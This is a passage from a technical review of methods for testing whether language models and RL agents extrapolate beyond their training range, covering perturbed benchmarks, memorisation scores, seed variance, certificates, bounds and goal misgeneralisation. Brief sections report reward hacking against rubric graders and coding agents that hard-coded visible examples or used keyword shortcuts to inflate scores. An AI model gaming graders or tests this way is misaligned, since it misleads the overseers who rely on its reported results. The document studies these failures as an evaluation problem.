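| Light-R1-7B-DS | 78.6 | 75.8 | 54.9 | 32.7 | 30.3 | 17.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B (base) | 33.4 | 27.4 | 3.1 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 0.0 |
| SRPO-Qwen-32B | 86.7 | 73.9 | 51.5 | 26.5 | 25.2 | 14.5 |
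| DAPO-Qwen-32B | 92.3 | 85.7 | 69.8 | 37.3 | 32.2 | 21.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 100.0 | 99.2 | 96.4 | 81.5 | 75.2 | 61.3 |
| OpenAI o4-mini-high | 100.0 | 98.2 | 93.4 | 93.4 | 87.0 | 76.7 |

Yao and colleagues recommend the strict score and report that 7-billion-parameter models lost an average of 47.9 per cent of their original score on AMC 2023, 58.8 per cent on AIME 2024 and 72.9 per cent on AIME 2025. They conclude that some reinforcement-learning methods rely on superficial heuristics. However, those averages include the base model, which lost more than any other model on AMC 2023 and AIME 2025. Without it, the five reinforcement-trained models lost an average of about 39, 57 and 67 per cent on the three tests, respectively.

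### What a strict score should be compared with

A strict score falls even when the choice of numbers makes no difference to the model, for the same reason that occasional slips ruin long tasks. If a model has an 80 per cent chance of solving any variant and its errors are independent, its chance of solving all five is

$$0.8^5 \approx 0.33$$

The model's score falls from 80 to 33 per cent even though it has not memorised any numbers. The same calculation for other success rates shows that weaker models lose a larger share of their score.

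| Chance of solving one variant (%) | Chance of solving all five (%) | Share of score lost (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3 | 94 |
| 80 | 33 | 59 |
| 90 | 59 | 34 |
| 95 | 77 | 19 |
| 99 | 95 | 4 |

Random errors alone would therefore produce the main pattern in the VAR-MATH results, in which small models lose much more than frontier models.

The baseline also depends on how the errors are spread. A model that always solves four problems in five, whatever numbers they contain, and never solves the fifth has loose and strict scores of 80 per cent. A model whose success depends on the numbers, so that it solves four of the five variants of every problem and always fails on the fifth, also has a loose score of 80 per cent, but its strict score is zero.

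To find the right baseline, a tester can give the model the original problem several times and work out how often five answers would all be right. With n answers, c of them correct, the estimate for one problem is

$$\binom{c}{5} \Big/ \binom{n}{5}$$

If 13 of 16 answers are correct, the estimate is 29 per cent. A strict score well below the average of these estimates would show that changing the numbers made a difference.

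Yao and colleagues compare the strict score with ordinary accuracy on the original problems. Light-R1-7B-DS scored 78.6 per cent on the original AMC problems. At that accuracy, five independent tries at each problem would all succeed between 30 and 78.6 per cent of the time, depending on how the model's errors were spread across the problems. Its strict score of 54.9 per cent is within that range, so random errors could explain the whole drop.

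The loose score avoids this problem because it doesn't require several successes in a row. Light-R1-7B-DS lost 2.8 points on AMC by this measure, which is less than the uncertainty in its original score. The base model Qwen2.5-MATH-7B lost 14 points, as one would expect if it remembered some of the original problems. All five reinforcement-trained 7B models lost a smaller share of their AMC score than the base model did, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that reinforcement learning mainly taught them particular numbers.

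Even a drop in the loose score could mean that the new numbers are harder. One AMC problem is to evaluate 2³ − 1³ + 4³ − 3³ + … + 18³ − 17³. Its variants can continue as far as 38³, so a model that adds the terms one by one has more of them to add. All four frontier models lost between six and seven points on AIME 2025, which could be due to harder numbers or to familiarity with the original problems.

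Some variants can't detect memorisation. Another AMC problem is to find the angle between two lines with slopes 2 and 1/3. Yao and colleagues chose new slopes that keep the angle at 45 degrees, so a model that had memorised "45" would pass every time.

### Consistency in current models

The strongest models of late 2026 are still measurably inconsistent, even on easy questions. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 text and image questions in families of four closely related questions. They built each family around a simple question that people would be surprised to see a leading model get wrong. In one, the model sees a picture of coffee mugs and has to count those in front that have no steam rising from them.

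The best five models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try. They averaged 86 per cent when they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and related questions.

Much of this difference could again come from combining several answers. A model with an independent 97 per cent chance of answering each of four questions correctly would get all four right about 89 per cent of the time. If each family is scored on one answer to each of its four questions, a model that always failed one question in 12 per cent of families, and no others, would get almost the same result. Random slips and consistent failures on particular variants can therefore produce nearly identical scores.

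The exam also provides little evidence about numerical range. About 73 per cent of the wrong answers came from questions about visual perception, where extra reasoning helped much less than it did on text. Kelly and colleagues have published only about a fifth of the questions, which makes it harder for later models to memorise the rest.

### A memorisation score for logic puzzles

*VAR-MATH* changes the numbers in test problems. A researcher who knows which problems a model trained on can change those instead. *Logic-RL* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2025) did this with puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The model has to work out who is a knight and who is a knave from what the characters say about each other.

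The researchers measured accuracy on the training puzzles, Acc, and a consistency ratio, CR, the share of solved puzzles that the model still solved after a small change. The change either replaced one character's statement or put the statements in a different order. The memorisation score is

$$\text{LiMem} = \text{Acc} \times (1 - \text{CR})$$

If a model solves 90 of 100 training puzzles and still solves 72 of those after the change, CR is 0.8 and the score is 0.9 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.18. This means the model solved 18 of the 100 puzzles only in their original form.

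Xie and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with supervised training on the model's own shortest correct answer to each puzzle. Supervised training quickly raised the memorisation score but only slightly improved accuracy on new puzzles. Reinforcement learning improved that accuracy much more and hardly changed the memorisation score. The results of Hou and colleagues suggest that using a single short answer per puzzle may have put supervised training at a disadvantage.

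Like the strict score, this one needs a baseline. A model that solves each puzzle with probability p, changed or not, scores p(1 − p) even though it has memorised nothing. That is 0.16 at 80 per cent accuracy and 0.25 at 50 per cent. Testing the unchanged puzzles twice would show how much of the score comes from random errors.

The score measures memory of particular puzzles, not whether the model can solve larger ones. To test that, Xie and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on puzzles with three to seven characters and tested it on puzzles with two and eight. Its accuracy rose from 49 to 99 per cent with two characters and from 1 to 67 per cent with eight. A program generated the puzzles, so the model had probably not memorised their answers. But knights-and-knaves puzzles are traditional, and the model may have seen some with eight characters during pretraining. Its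 initial accuracy of 1 per cent does show that it could rarely solve puzzles of that size before the reinforcement learning.

The researchers also report that training on these puzzles improved the model's results by 125 per cent on AIME and 38 per cent on AMC, which they present as transfer to a very different kind of task. They tested it on the AIME problems from 2021 to 2024 and the AMC problems from 2022 and 2023. Qwen2.5-7B could complete many recent problems from both competitions in the contamination test, so some of this improvement may be better recall.

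### Changing the rules of arithmetic

Another way to prevent recall is to make the remembered answer wrong. *MATHEMAGIC* (O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues, 2025) does this by giving familiar symbols new meanings. For example, a plus sign might mean multiplication, or every result might be 5 larger than usual. A program generates the problems at test time, and the model either receives the new rule or has to infer it from examples.

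With no rule and no examples, GPT-5 scored about 20 per cent, which is roughly how often the ordinary answer happened to be right. It scored 87 per cent with 512 examples, and 96 per cent when it was also given the rule. Models often fell back on ordinary arithmetic when they had only a few examples.

Familiarity can therefore make this test harder. After 64 examples, the general version of Qwen2.5 7B scored 34.7 per cent, while the version trained specially for mathematics scored 20.4 per cent. A low score may reflect trouble setting aside an old rule rather than an inability to extend it to larger numbers. DELTA avoided this interference by inventing a new programming language.

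### Models with a known training range

Researchers can know exactly which numbers a model was trained on if they train it from scratch. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained small language models with 86 and 152 million parameters, mostly on equal amounts of web text and generated arithmetic. The models learned to predict text, without reinforcement learning, so the results show how the range of numbers in training can limit a language model but not how reinforcement learning would affect that limit.

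In the standard version of the arithmetic data, each problem starts with a number from 0 to 999. The model then adds or subtracts a number from 1 to 99, or multiplies by a number from 2 to 12. Some problems combine two operations, but never addition followed by multiplication.

The main 152-million-parameter model solved all 200 test problems that used that missing order, adding and then multiplying. Models trained only on web text solved none, so the generated arithmetic must have supplied the skill.

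Larger numbers were a different matter. The researchers tested single operations, and accuracy fell to almost nothing just outside the training range:

- **Adding or subtracting three-digit numbers:** no model got more than 0.5 per cent right.
- **Multiplying by 16:** no model got more than 4 per cent right.
- **Multiplying four-digit numbers:** every model but one got at most 4 per cent right.

The exception was the main 152-million-parameter model, which had trained with starting numbers up to 2,999. It solved 95 of 200 problems with four-digit numbers. Forty-nine of the 200 were within its training range, so it must have solved at least 46 of the 151 outside it, or about 30 per cent. It solved no problems with five-digit numbers.

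The three-digit failures could partly reflect unfamiliar inputs, because the models had never been given a three-digit number to add or subtract. An extra digit can't explain the failures at 16, which has two digits, like the trained multipliers 10, 11 and 12. But a model might have learned each multiplier up to 12 separately, in which case multiplying by 16 would require a new method as well as a larger number.

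The models were also sensitive to wording. On problems inside the training range, they scored up to 99 per cent in familiar formats but at most 2 per cent when Lee and colleagues asked the same questions in ordinary English.

### Does pretraining carry a model past the boundary?

These small models had no broader training in arithmetic. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) instead applied supervised fine-tuning to pretrained models, using additions of numbers with up to n digits, and then tested the models on slightly longer numbers. The models had to write the answer without showing any working.

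| Model | Longest trained number, n (digits) | Up to n digits (%) | n + 1 or n + 2 digits (%) | n + 3 or n + 4 digits (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM-135M | 6 | 94.7 | 15.9 | 0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 15 | 94.4 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 20 | 76.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Lucie 7B | 30 | 98.6 | 13.6 | 2.3 |

Independent errors in individual digits can't explain such sudden drops. If Qwen3's error rate per digit stayed the same as inside the range, it would still get more than half of the 22-digit sums right.

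Accuracy fell sharply once the numbers were longer than those used in fine-tuning, even though the models had been pretrained on large amounts of text. That text may have contained few sums with more than 20 digits, but seven- and eight-digit numbers are common, and SmolLM still did poorly with them. Testing the same models before fine-tuning would show whether they had never been able to add the longer numbers or had lost that ability during fine-tuning.

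A model's accuracy on longer numbers also depends on how it represents the digits. When Barman and colleagues gave Qwen3 an extra signal marking each digit's column, without telling it how to carry, its accuracy rose from 0 to 73 per cent on numbers of 21 and 22 digits and from 0 to 34 per cent on numbers of 23 and 24. Some of the original failure therefore came from difficulty lining up the digits.

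## Whether the score inside the range predicts the score outside it

Held-out tests take time to build and run, so developers often watch the score on training tasks and assume that performance elsewhere rises with it. This works only if a higher score inside the training range goes with a higher score outside it, whether the developer is comparing different agents, runs of the same agent from different random seeds, or earlier and later stages of training.

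Including untrained agents in a comparison can also make the relation between scores inside and outside the range look stronger than it is. Untrained agents fail both inside and outside the range, so mixing them with trained agents will produce a strong correlation on almost any task. Developers usually need to know whether the relation holds among agents that already do well inside the range.

### Equal scores inside, unequal scores outside

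Training tasks are often underspecified, meaning that several solutions score equally well in training but behave differently elsewhere. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) trains several models that all fit the same data, and concludes that performance inside and outside the training distribution need not be linked. Without further assumptions, the in-distribution score is therefore an unreliable way to choose a model for use elsewhere. The paper studies models that make predictions, but the same problem arises in the heap game, where the memoriser and the multiple-of-4 policy score equally well inside the training range and behave differently outside it.

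*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) suggests writing down what the model should do as a contract, then looking for violations with specially designed inputs, called stress tests. In the heap game, the contract could be to leave a multiple of 4 from any winnable heap, and a heap of 23 would be a stress test.

Trained agents show the same pattern. Among the deeper networks that Cobbe and colleagues trained on CoinRun, the one with the highest training score had the lowest score on new levels. Zhao and colleagues found that choosing an algorithm by its training return means choosing the wrong one when the test changes physical parameters such as mass.

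Chen, Jiao and colleagues (2026) compared training reward with later test accuracy for language models in *CircuitLens*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math models by reinforcement learning on different selections of mathematics problems. One selection contained the problems that least activated 46 parts of the network associated with reasoning. The 7-billion-parameter models trained on it ended with an average reward of 0.265, but had the best average accuracy of the seven main conditions on two benchmarks, GSM8K and Minerva. Another selection produced the highest reward, 0.775, but lower accuracy on the 2024 AIME than a random selection. The correlation between reward and test accuracy was −0.18 across runs and 0.03 across the seven conditions.

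However, each condition had its own training problems, and a model that trains on hard problems earns less reward even if it learns more. The result is therefore a reason not to choose training data by reward, but it doesn't show that scores on a common set of training tasks would be equally uninformative. There were also only seven conditions, so the 95 per cent confidence interval for the correlation of 0.03 is wide, from about −0.74 to 0.77.

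*Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (2025) reports a clearer negative result for tasks about what other people know and believe. Reinforcement learning greatly improved scores on the kinds of task used in training. But on OpenToM, a held-out benchmark, the trained models scored between 56.9 and 61.8 per cent, and the untrained model scored 59.2 per cent. Training on one dataset lowered accuracy on another from 27 to 14.5 per cent.

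The relation held much better in *ProRetrieval* (2026), where models learned to write small programs to search a document collection. Human annotators wrote 300 queries per domain that differed from the training queries, and scores on them were within 3 points of the in-distribution scores. Reinforcement learning still beat supervised fine-tuning by 10 points. With only 300 queries, a success rate of 80 per cent is uncertain by about 4.5 points either way, so the true gap between in-distribution and new queries could be somewhat larger. The new queries also needed the same kind of program as the training queries.

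A developer who finds that the score inside the training range reliably predicts the score outside it for pole length can't assume that the same holds for sensor noise. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) separates five things that can change: the starting states, what the agent observes, how its actions are carried out, how the environment responds, and the reward. In published benchmarks and the paper's own experiments in small grid worlds, the ranking of methods depended on which of these changed.

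### Held-out scores that peak and then fall

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained models using rubrics, which are lists of criteria for grading an answer, and tracked two scores during training on medical questions outside the training data. The proxy score was based on the kind of grading used in training, while the gold score was meant to measure real quality. Both rose until about step 240, when the gold score peaked at 31.2 per cent. The gold score then declined while the proxy score rose to 72 per cent. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps. Late in training, the average training reward was 98 per cent for the medical model and 94.8 per cent for the science model, so it did not reveal the decline in either model's gold score.

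Much of this divergence is reward hacking, in which a model learns to get higher scores from the grader without giving better answers. An exact checker, such as a program that verifies a move in the heap game, makes reward hacking harder.

A drop in the training score does sometimes signal a drop in the validation score. In *Autorubric* (2026), the score on 81 validation prompts peaked at 0.795 at step 25 and fell to 0.629 by step 45. The average training score also fell, from 0.825 in the third pass through the data to 0.698 in the fifth. *Autorubric* notes that step 25 was chosen afterwards as the best of ten checkpoints, so the peak may be partly luck.

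Whether the score inside the range predicts the score outside it can depend on which held-out score the tester uses. In *EvoLM* (2025), pass@16 fell sharply after four passes through the reinforcement-learning data, while the share of correct answers kept rising. Early scores can also be misleading. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), models scored from 7.3 to 73.2 on a programming benchmark after one pass, mostly because some had learned the answer format faster than others. By the fifth pass, their scores were similar.

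### AgentSWE

A gap of this kind can appear without any further training. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build other agents. In ten of the tasks, the builder received two example cases and a written requirement, such as one for an agent that translates scientific PDFs or proves theorems. It could test its work on the examples and get feedback. The researchers then froze the finished agent and ran it on six new cases. A language model graded each result out of 100 against the requirement, and runs that crashed, timed out or produced no usable output scored zero.

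Five builders attempted each task, giving 50 runs. Eleven runs ended development with at least 90 points on the two examples, but the agents they delivered averaged 9.9 on the new cases. One of the eleven had hard-coded the examples.

This is strong evidence that an agent can score highly on two examples and still fail to meet a broad requirement. It is weaker evidence about extrapolation, because the new cases were chosen to cover parts of the requirement that the examples left out. Many agents also failed at a more basic level. Of the runs on new cases that the researchers traced across the building tasks, 58 per cent failed the automatic checks, nearly always because of an error or a timeout.

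Another set of tasks gives a fairer comparison, where the builder improved an existing agent and the visible and hidden cases came from the same pool. The chosen versions gained an average of 13.1 points on the visible cases and 1.8 on the hidden ones. Some of that difference is luck, because the benchmark kept whichever version did best on the visible cases, but some comes from a real shortcut. On one benchmark, two builders wrote instructions for the visible task categories and chose between them by keyword. This raised the visible scores by 8.1 and 59.4 points and lowered the hidden scores by about 15 points each.

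### Five summary measures

Even when a tester has scores from both inside and outside the range, the conclusion can depend on how the tester combines them. Suppose two agents, and the specialists for each distance, have the following success rates.

| Test tasks | Agent A (%) | Agent B (%) | Specialist (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the range | 98 | 60 | |
| Just outside | 90 | 55 | 95 |
| Further out | 75 | 50 | 80 |
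| Furthest | 3 | 45 | 50 |

Five common measures disagree about which agent generalises better:

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B | Better agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap: in-range score minus average held-out score | 42 | 10 | B |
| Ratio: average held-out score divided by in-range score | 0.57 | 0.83 | B |
| Geometric mean of the three held-out scores | 27.3 | 49.8 | B |
| Area under the distance curve, with steps of 1 | 168 | 150 | A |
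| Average held-out score divided by the specialist's average | 0.75 | 0.67 | A |

B's gap and ratio look good partly because B scores poorly inside the training range, as was also true of the random heap-game policy's gap. If B's in-range score rose to 80 and its out-of-range score stayed the same, its gap would triple to 30 and its ratio would fall to 0.63. Both measures would look worse even though the agent had improved.

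The geometric mean is very sensitive to scores near zero. Raising A's furthest score from 3 to 6 would lift its geometric mean from 27 to 34, but add only 3 to the area. Neither the ratio nor the geometric mean works for returns that can be negative.

Which agent compares better with a specialist depends on how the scores are averaged. Dividing each agent's average score by the specialist's average favours A, but dividing the scores at each distance and then averaging the ratios gives 0.65 for A and 0.70 for B. The second method gives more weight to B's 45 per cent at the furthest distance, where the specialist scores only 50 per cent.

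The right measure depends on how people will use the agent. If they will use it at all three distances equally often, the area is proportional to its expected success rate. If a near-total failure at any distance would be serious, the lowest score matters more. A tester should therefore publish the score at every distance alongside any summary.

### Why seeds matter more than episodes

Suppose an agent succeeds in 70 per cent of 1,000 test episodes. The 95 per cent margin of error is

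$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{1000}} \approx 0.028$$

or about 3 points either way. This describes how precisely the test measured one trained agent. Another training run of the same algorithm would produce a different agent, and a claim about the algorithm has to allow for that.

The scores of Packer and colleagues include a standard deviation of 6.67 points between training runs. With five runs, the margin of error for the algorithm's average is

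$$2.776 \times \frac{6.67}{\sqrt{5}} \approx 8.3$$

The margin uses a factor of 2.776 instead of 1.96 because five runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. The table is based on an assumed 1,000 test episodes per run, so sampling error accounts for a small part of the 6.67 points, and extra episodes would hardly reduce the margin.

| Training runs | Episodes per run | Total episodes | Margin of error (points) |
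|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 8.3 |
| 5 | 10,000 | 50,000 | 8.1 |
| 10 | 500 | 5,000 | 4.9 |
| 20 | 250 | 5,000 | 3.3 |

Running ten times as many episodes reduces the margin by 0.2 points. Spreading the original 5,000 episodes over 20 runs reduces it by 5 points, but requires training 15 more agents. A tester who pooled the 5,000 episodes from five runs and treated them as independent would get a margin of only 1.3 points, which is far too small. Comparing two algorithms is harder because the margin for the difference between them is larger, at almost 10 points if each has five runs with this standard deviation.

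Experiments by Chen and colleagues show how much allowing for differences between training runs can change a conclusion. When they compared one pair of trained models question by question on GSM8K, the advantage of their best selection over a random one looked very secure (p = 0.00033). But an analysis of three benchmarks that allowed for these differences gave a 91.3 per cent probability that the selection helped at all.

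*Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026) had the same problem with a controller for a block-pushing task. An earlier analysis resampled 48 test tasks but used only one trained model of each kind, and a later one used five. For the network designed to respect the task's symmetries, the error was 0.97 degrees lower on unseen cases than on seen ones, with an interval from 2.41 lower to 0.47 higher. Using 2.776 instead of 1.96 as the multiplier would widen this interval to between 3.0 lower and 1.1 higher.

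Results vary between runs much more in some settings than in others. In *Where and What to Reward?*, two training runs of a language model differed by at most 2.1 points on every benchmark but one, where they differed by 4. In AgentSWE, the same builder did the same task three times and delivered agents that scored 32.8, 33.3 and 90.5. A tester can train a few agents first to estimate the spread, then decide how many more to train.

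*Distributionally-Verifiable Rewards for Human-Behavior Simulation* (2026) is a good example of how to report results. It trains each method with three seeds, scores each run separately, and gives the mean and standard deviation along with the individual results. It also tests the final version of each model instead of choosing a version by its validation score. However, its reinforcement-learning runs all start from the same fine-tuned model, so their spread doesn't include variation from fine-tuning.

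A report on extrapolation should also pair each run's in-range score with its held-out score. Readers can then see whether the runs that did best inside the range also did best outside it, which separate averages would not show.

### Certificates of correct generalisation

Counting successes can require many test tasks, and a failed episode doesn't show which step went wrong. In *Certificate-Guided Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, Subramanian, Žikelić and Bansal (2026) try to score every step instead. They use numbered families of tasks in which the agent must reach a goal and avoid unsafe states. Each task shifts the start, the goal or both by a fixed amount. In one family, a car drives around an obstacle, and the start and goal both move one unit left from one task to the next.

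A neural network learns a function C(s, i), called a certificate, that assigns a number to each state s in task i. It trains on demonstrations from the first few tasks and should satisfy four conditions:

1. C is zero or positive at every safe state in a demonstration.
2. C falls by more than a fixed amount εᵢ at each step until the agent reaches the goal.
3. C is higher at the goal of one task than at the start of the next.
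4. C is negative at every unsafe state.

Suppose C starts at 10 and falls by more than 0.5 at each step. The demonstration must reach the goal within 20 steps, because C would otherwise drop below zero. So a function that satisfies all four conditions proves that the demonstrations succeed.

The researchers evaluate a new agent by running it on later tasks and measuring the percentage of states that violate a condition. They trained agents on five car tasks and tested them on 15 more. For two kinds of robot arm, they used four training tasks and six test tasks. Across ten runs of each experiment, algorithms with fewer violations solved more of the unseen tasks. Two methods designed for generalisation, GenRL and VariBAD, had few violations when there were no obstacles. With obstacles, most algorithms did badly, and some runs had violations at over 90 per cent of states.

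Some of this agreement follows from the scoring. After a collision, every remaining step counts as a violation, so an agent that hits an obstacle early gets a high violation rate as well as a failed task. The certificate also has to extrapolate beyond its training range, because it is trained on the first five car tasks and then used to judge the next 15. The proof covers the demonstrations but not these later tasks.

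The method also needs a planner that can supply both successful and unsafe demonstrations. Subramanian and colleagues acknowledge that good demonstrations may not be available in complex environments. The method could also mark down an agent that reaches the goal by an unusual but safe route. Its main advantage is that a developer can look for the fault in the states where violations occur.

### Bounds for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

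A generalisation bound gives a minimum for a model's average score on new problems, with a stated level of confidence. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, derive one for language models. For rewards between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$R \geq \hat{R} - \left(1 + \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\right)\sqrt{\frac{C\ln 2 + 2\ln C + \ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}$$

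Here R is the true average reward on problems from the training distribution, and R̂ is the average measured on m training problems with n answers each. C is the number of bits needed to describe how training changed the model. Few changes can be described in a small number of bits, so it is less likely that one of them fits the training problems by chance.

Ordinary reinforcement learning changes the model far too much for the bound to be useful. The researchers therefore trained a normal model first, then taught its skills to a copy of the base model with only 3,984 adjustable numbers, each rounded to one of five values. For mathematics, describing these numbers took 7,726 bits, and the training set had 456,285 problems. With these figures, the formula subtracts about 9 points at 95 per cent confidence. It subtracts another 2 points because the researchers measured the reward on a sample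 of 4,096 problems. Across four subjects, the guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 points below the compressed model's measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the base model's.

This bound applies only to new problems from the training distribution. A second version covers a different distribution:

$$R_{\text{new}} \geq \hat{R}_{\text{new}} - \left(1 + \frac{1}{\sqrt{n'}}\right)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2m'}}$$

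The bound assumes that the tester has m′ problems drawn at random from the new distribution, can check n′ answers to each, and chose the model without using those problems. The formula doesn't use the in-range score, so the bound is a confidence limit for an ordinary held-out test, not a prediction from training performance. With 1,000 problems and 64 answers each, it subtracts about 5 points from the test score. It applies to one trained model, so it doesn't account for variation between seeds. If the sample contains only eight-digit sums, the bound doesn't apply to twelve-digit ones.

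Zhu and colleagues used this version to test each model on the other three subjects. In nine of the twelve combinations, the guaranteed accuracy was higher than the base model's measured accuracy. The mathematics model did best, improving by 25.9 points on general knowledge. The worst result was 4 points below the base model, for a model trained to write database queries and tested on mathematics. More than half of that shortfall comes from the allowance the bound subtracts.

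### Benchmark results as claims about transfer

Vinitsky (2026) argues in *RL is bottlenecked by evaluation, not algorithms* that every paper proposing a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes a claim about generalisation, whether or not it states one. Few readers need a better Atari player. They care about the result because they hope the improvement will carry over to their own problems, which the paper doesn't name and the benchmark may not resemble. In computer vision, by contrast, standard image collections were similar enough to practical problems to be obvious stand-ins for them.

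Vinitsky uses this to explain why researchers still rely on variants of PPO after about a decade. PPO has worked in games, robotics and language models, which gives people a reason to expect it to work on the next problem. Better benchmark results for a new algorithm are much weaker evidence. The essay has no data to separate this explanation from others, such as researchers' familiarity with PPO and the software already built around it.

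As a remedy, Vinitsky suggests testing algorithms on very many benchmarks and agreeing on a rule for ranking the algorithms. Faster simulators would make this practical, although they help algorithms that need many environment steps more than those that need more computation per step. The benchmarks would still be stand-ins for the problems people care about.

The number of seeds is another obstacle, since Vinitsky notes that even 50 may be too few to establish a difference. With the standard deviation of 6.67 points used above and 50 runs of each algorithm, the difference between them has a margin of error of about 2.6 points, so the comparison could easily miss a true improvement of 2 points.

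## Whether success outside the range shows that a rule was learned

An agent can score well outside its training range by using a shortcut that also works there. Suppose an agent learns the heap game with a move limit of three from heaps of up to 9 stones, and sees the heap size as decimal digits. It divides the last digit by 4 and takes as many stones as the remainder. This gives the right move from every winnable heap in the 20s, 40s, 60s and 80s, because 20 is a multiple of 4. A tester who scored first moves from those heaps would record a perfect result on heaps up to almost ten times the largest size in training. But from 31 stones, the agent takes one stone when it should take three.

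Adding heaps in the 30s would expose this shortcut, but no finite test can rule out every shortcut. A policy could follow the right rule up to the largest heap tested and take one stone from anything larger. Testing on random positions helps a little, because a policy that fails on 1 per cent of positions would get 300 random ones all right only about 5 per cent of the time. A perfect score on 300 positions is therefore good evidence that the failure rate is below 1 per cent, but only for positions drawn in the same way.

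A tester can learn more by finding out how the agent succeeded. One approach is to change the task so that a shortcut and a rule would lead to different actions. Another is to look at what the network computes.

### Breaking a suspected cue

A cue intervention breaks the link between a suspected cue and the right action without changing the rest of the task. For an agent suspected of relying on the last digit, the tester would keep that digit and change the one before it.

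| Heap | Stones taken under the multiple-of-4 rule | Stones taken under the last-digit shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | 1 | 1 |
| 31 | 3 | 1 |
| 23 | 3 | 3 |
| 33 | 1 | 3 |

The tester chooses a cue by looking for anything that always accompanied reward in training, such as a position, a colour or an opponent's habit. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) expect agents to favour cues that are simpler than the intended goal or that turn up more often, so these are good ones to try first.

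Before running the test, the tester should write down what the agent would do under each hypothesis, including how often an agent that ignored the cue would seem to follow it by chance. The altered task must be no harder than the original, as when Blüml and colleagues froze the opponent's paddle in Pong. If the agent's actions match none of the predictions, the tester's list of hypotheses was incomplete.

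### The moved coin

Langosco and colleagues tested whether agents trained on CoinRun seek the coin or just run right. They trained PPO agents on 100,000 generated levels in which the coin was always against the wall at the right-hand end, then tested them on levels with the coin in a random place that the agent could reach.

The agents generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. They still avoided obstacles and enemies on the way, so their skills had carried over to the new levels but their goal had not. In slides on the work, Langosco and colleagues distinguish this from a failure of capability, which they illustrate by changing the contrast of the image the agent sees.

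An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes touch it by accident. The researchers estimated how often this happens by working out how many coins an agent would collect if the coins were invisible. Agents trained only with the coin at the end missed it slightly less often than expected from this baseline, so the coin may have had a small influence on them.

When the researchers placed the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agents missed it far less often than after training on the original 100,000 levels, which varied the terrain and enemies but always put the coin at the end. Placing it randomly in more levels reduced the misses further.

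An agent that ran past the coin might have been moving right or seeking the wall at the end, so the researchers made the wall permeable. If the agent were seeking the wall, it should have stopped there or come back to it, but it kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall.

Like A2C, PPO trains a critic to estimate future reward. The critic gave its highest estimates just before the wall, so it had learned a different cue than the policy had, although they shared most of a network.

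Langosco and colleagues found similar failures in three other tasks:

- **A maze with cheese in the top right corner.** When the cheese moved, the agent still went to the corner. Training with the cheese anywhere in a small region around the corner helped only partly, and the agent kept using location as a cue until the region was quite large.
- **A maze with a yellow line as the goal.** Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, the agent usually went for the gem, in 89 per cent of 102 trials. Training had never determined whether colour or shape mattered, so neither choice is clearly wrong.
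- **A maze with keys and chests.** The agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. It trained with twice as many chests as keys. With twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless.

The last case is a numerical change because only the ratio of keys to chests fell outside the training range. Collecting every key had worked well when keys were scarce.

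Langosco and colleagues also propose a formal way to separate the two kinds of failure. If the agent earns little reward on a path τ through the environment, they ask whether that path is more probable for an agent pursuing some goal R or for a simple policy d that only reacts to what is in front of it:

$$\sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R) \;>\; \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

Here η gives the probability of each goal or simple policy before anyone sees the path. If the left side is larger, the failure counts as goal misgeneralisation. In a small grid world, the test assigned a 99.99 per cent probability of being goal-directed to paths that headed for the wrong square, and about 7 per cent to paths that mostly wandered at random. The researchers constructed these paths themselves, so the test has not yet been shown to work on trained agents, and it quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

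### Predicting which cue an agent will follow

A tester would need fewer interventions if the training history showed which cues the agent might be relying on. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied this in small mazes where the goal was an object with a colour and a shape, such as a red cross. They trained 108 PPO agents on one goal or on two in succession, and another 190 with a second, unrewarded object in the maze.

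Each agent then faced 276 test environments containing two objects, with 100 episodes in each. Some of the objects had a colour or shape that had never been part of a training goal. Training did not specify which object an agent should prefer, yet the agents were fairly consistent. For each agent, Brown and Young fitted a score for each object to three quarters of the agent's choices. In the remaining quarter, the scores correctly predicted the agent's preferred object in 89.7 per cent of the pairs with a clear preference.

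Shape usually influenced the agents' preferences more than colour did, and the cross shape had the most influence. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, whereas one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Black, which was also the colour of the maze walls, had the least influence.

Earlier goals also continued to affect what agents valued after they were trained on new ones. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still valued blue objects and diamonds. If the two goals shared a feature, the second stage of training made the agent value that feature more, and the agent learned less about the new feature. For example, an agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross.

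Brown and Young then tried to predict these preferences from the training history. Their method represents an agent by a list w of ten numbers. An object with features φ has the value

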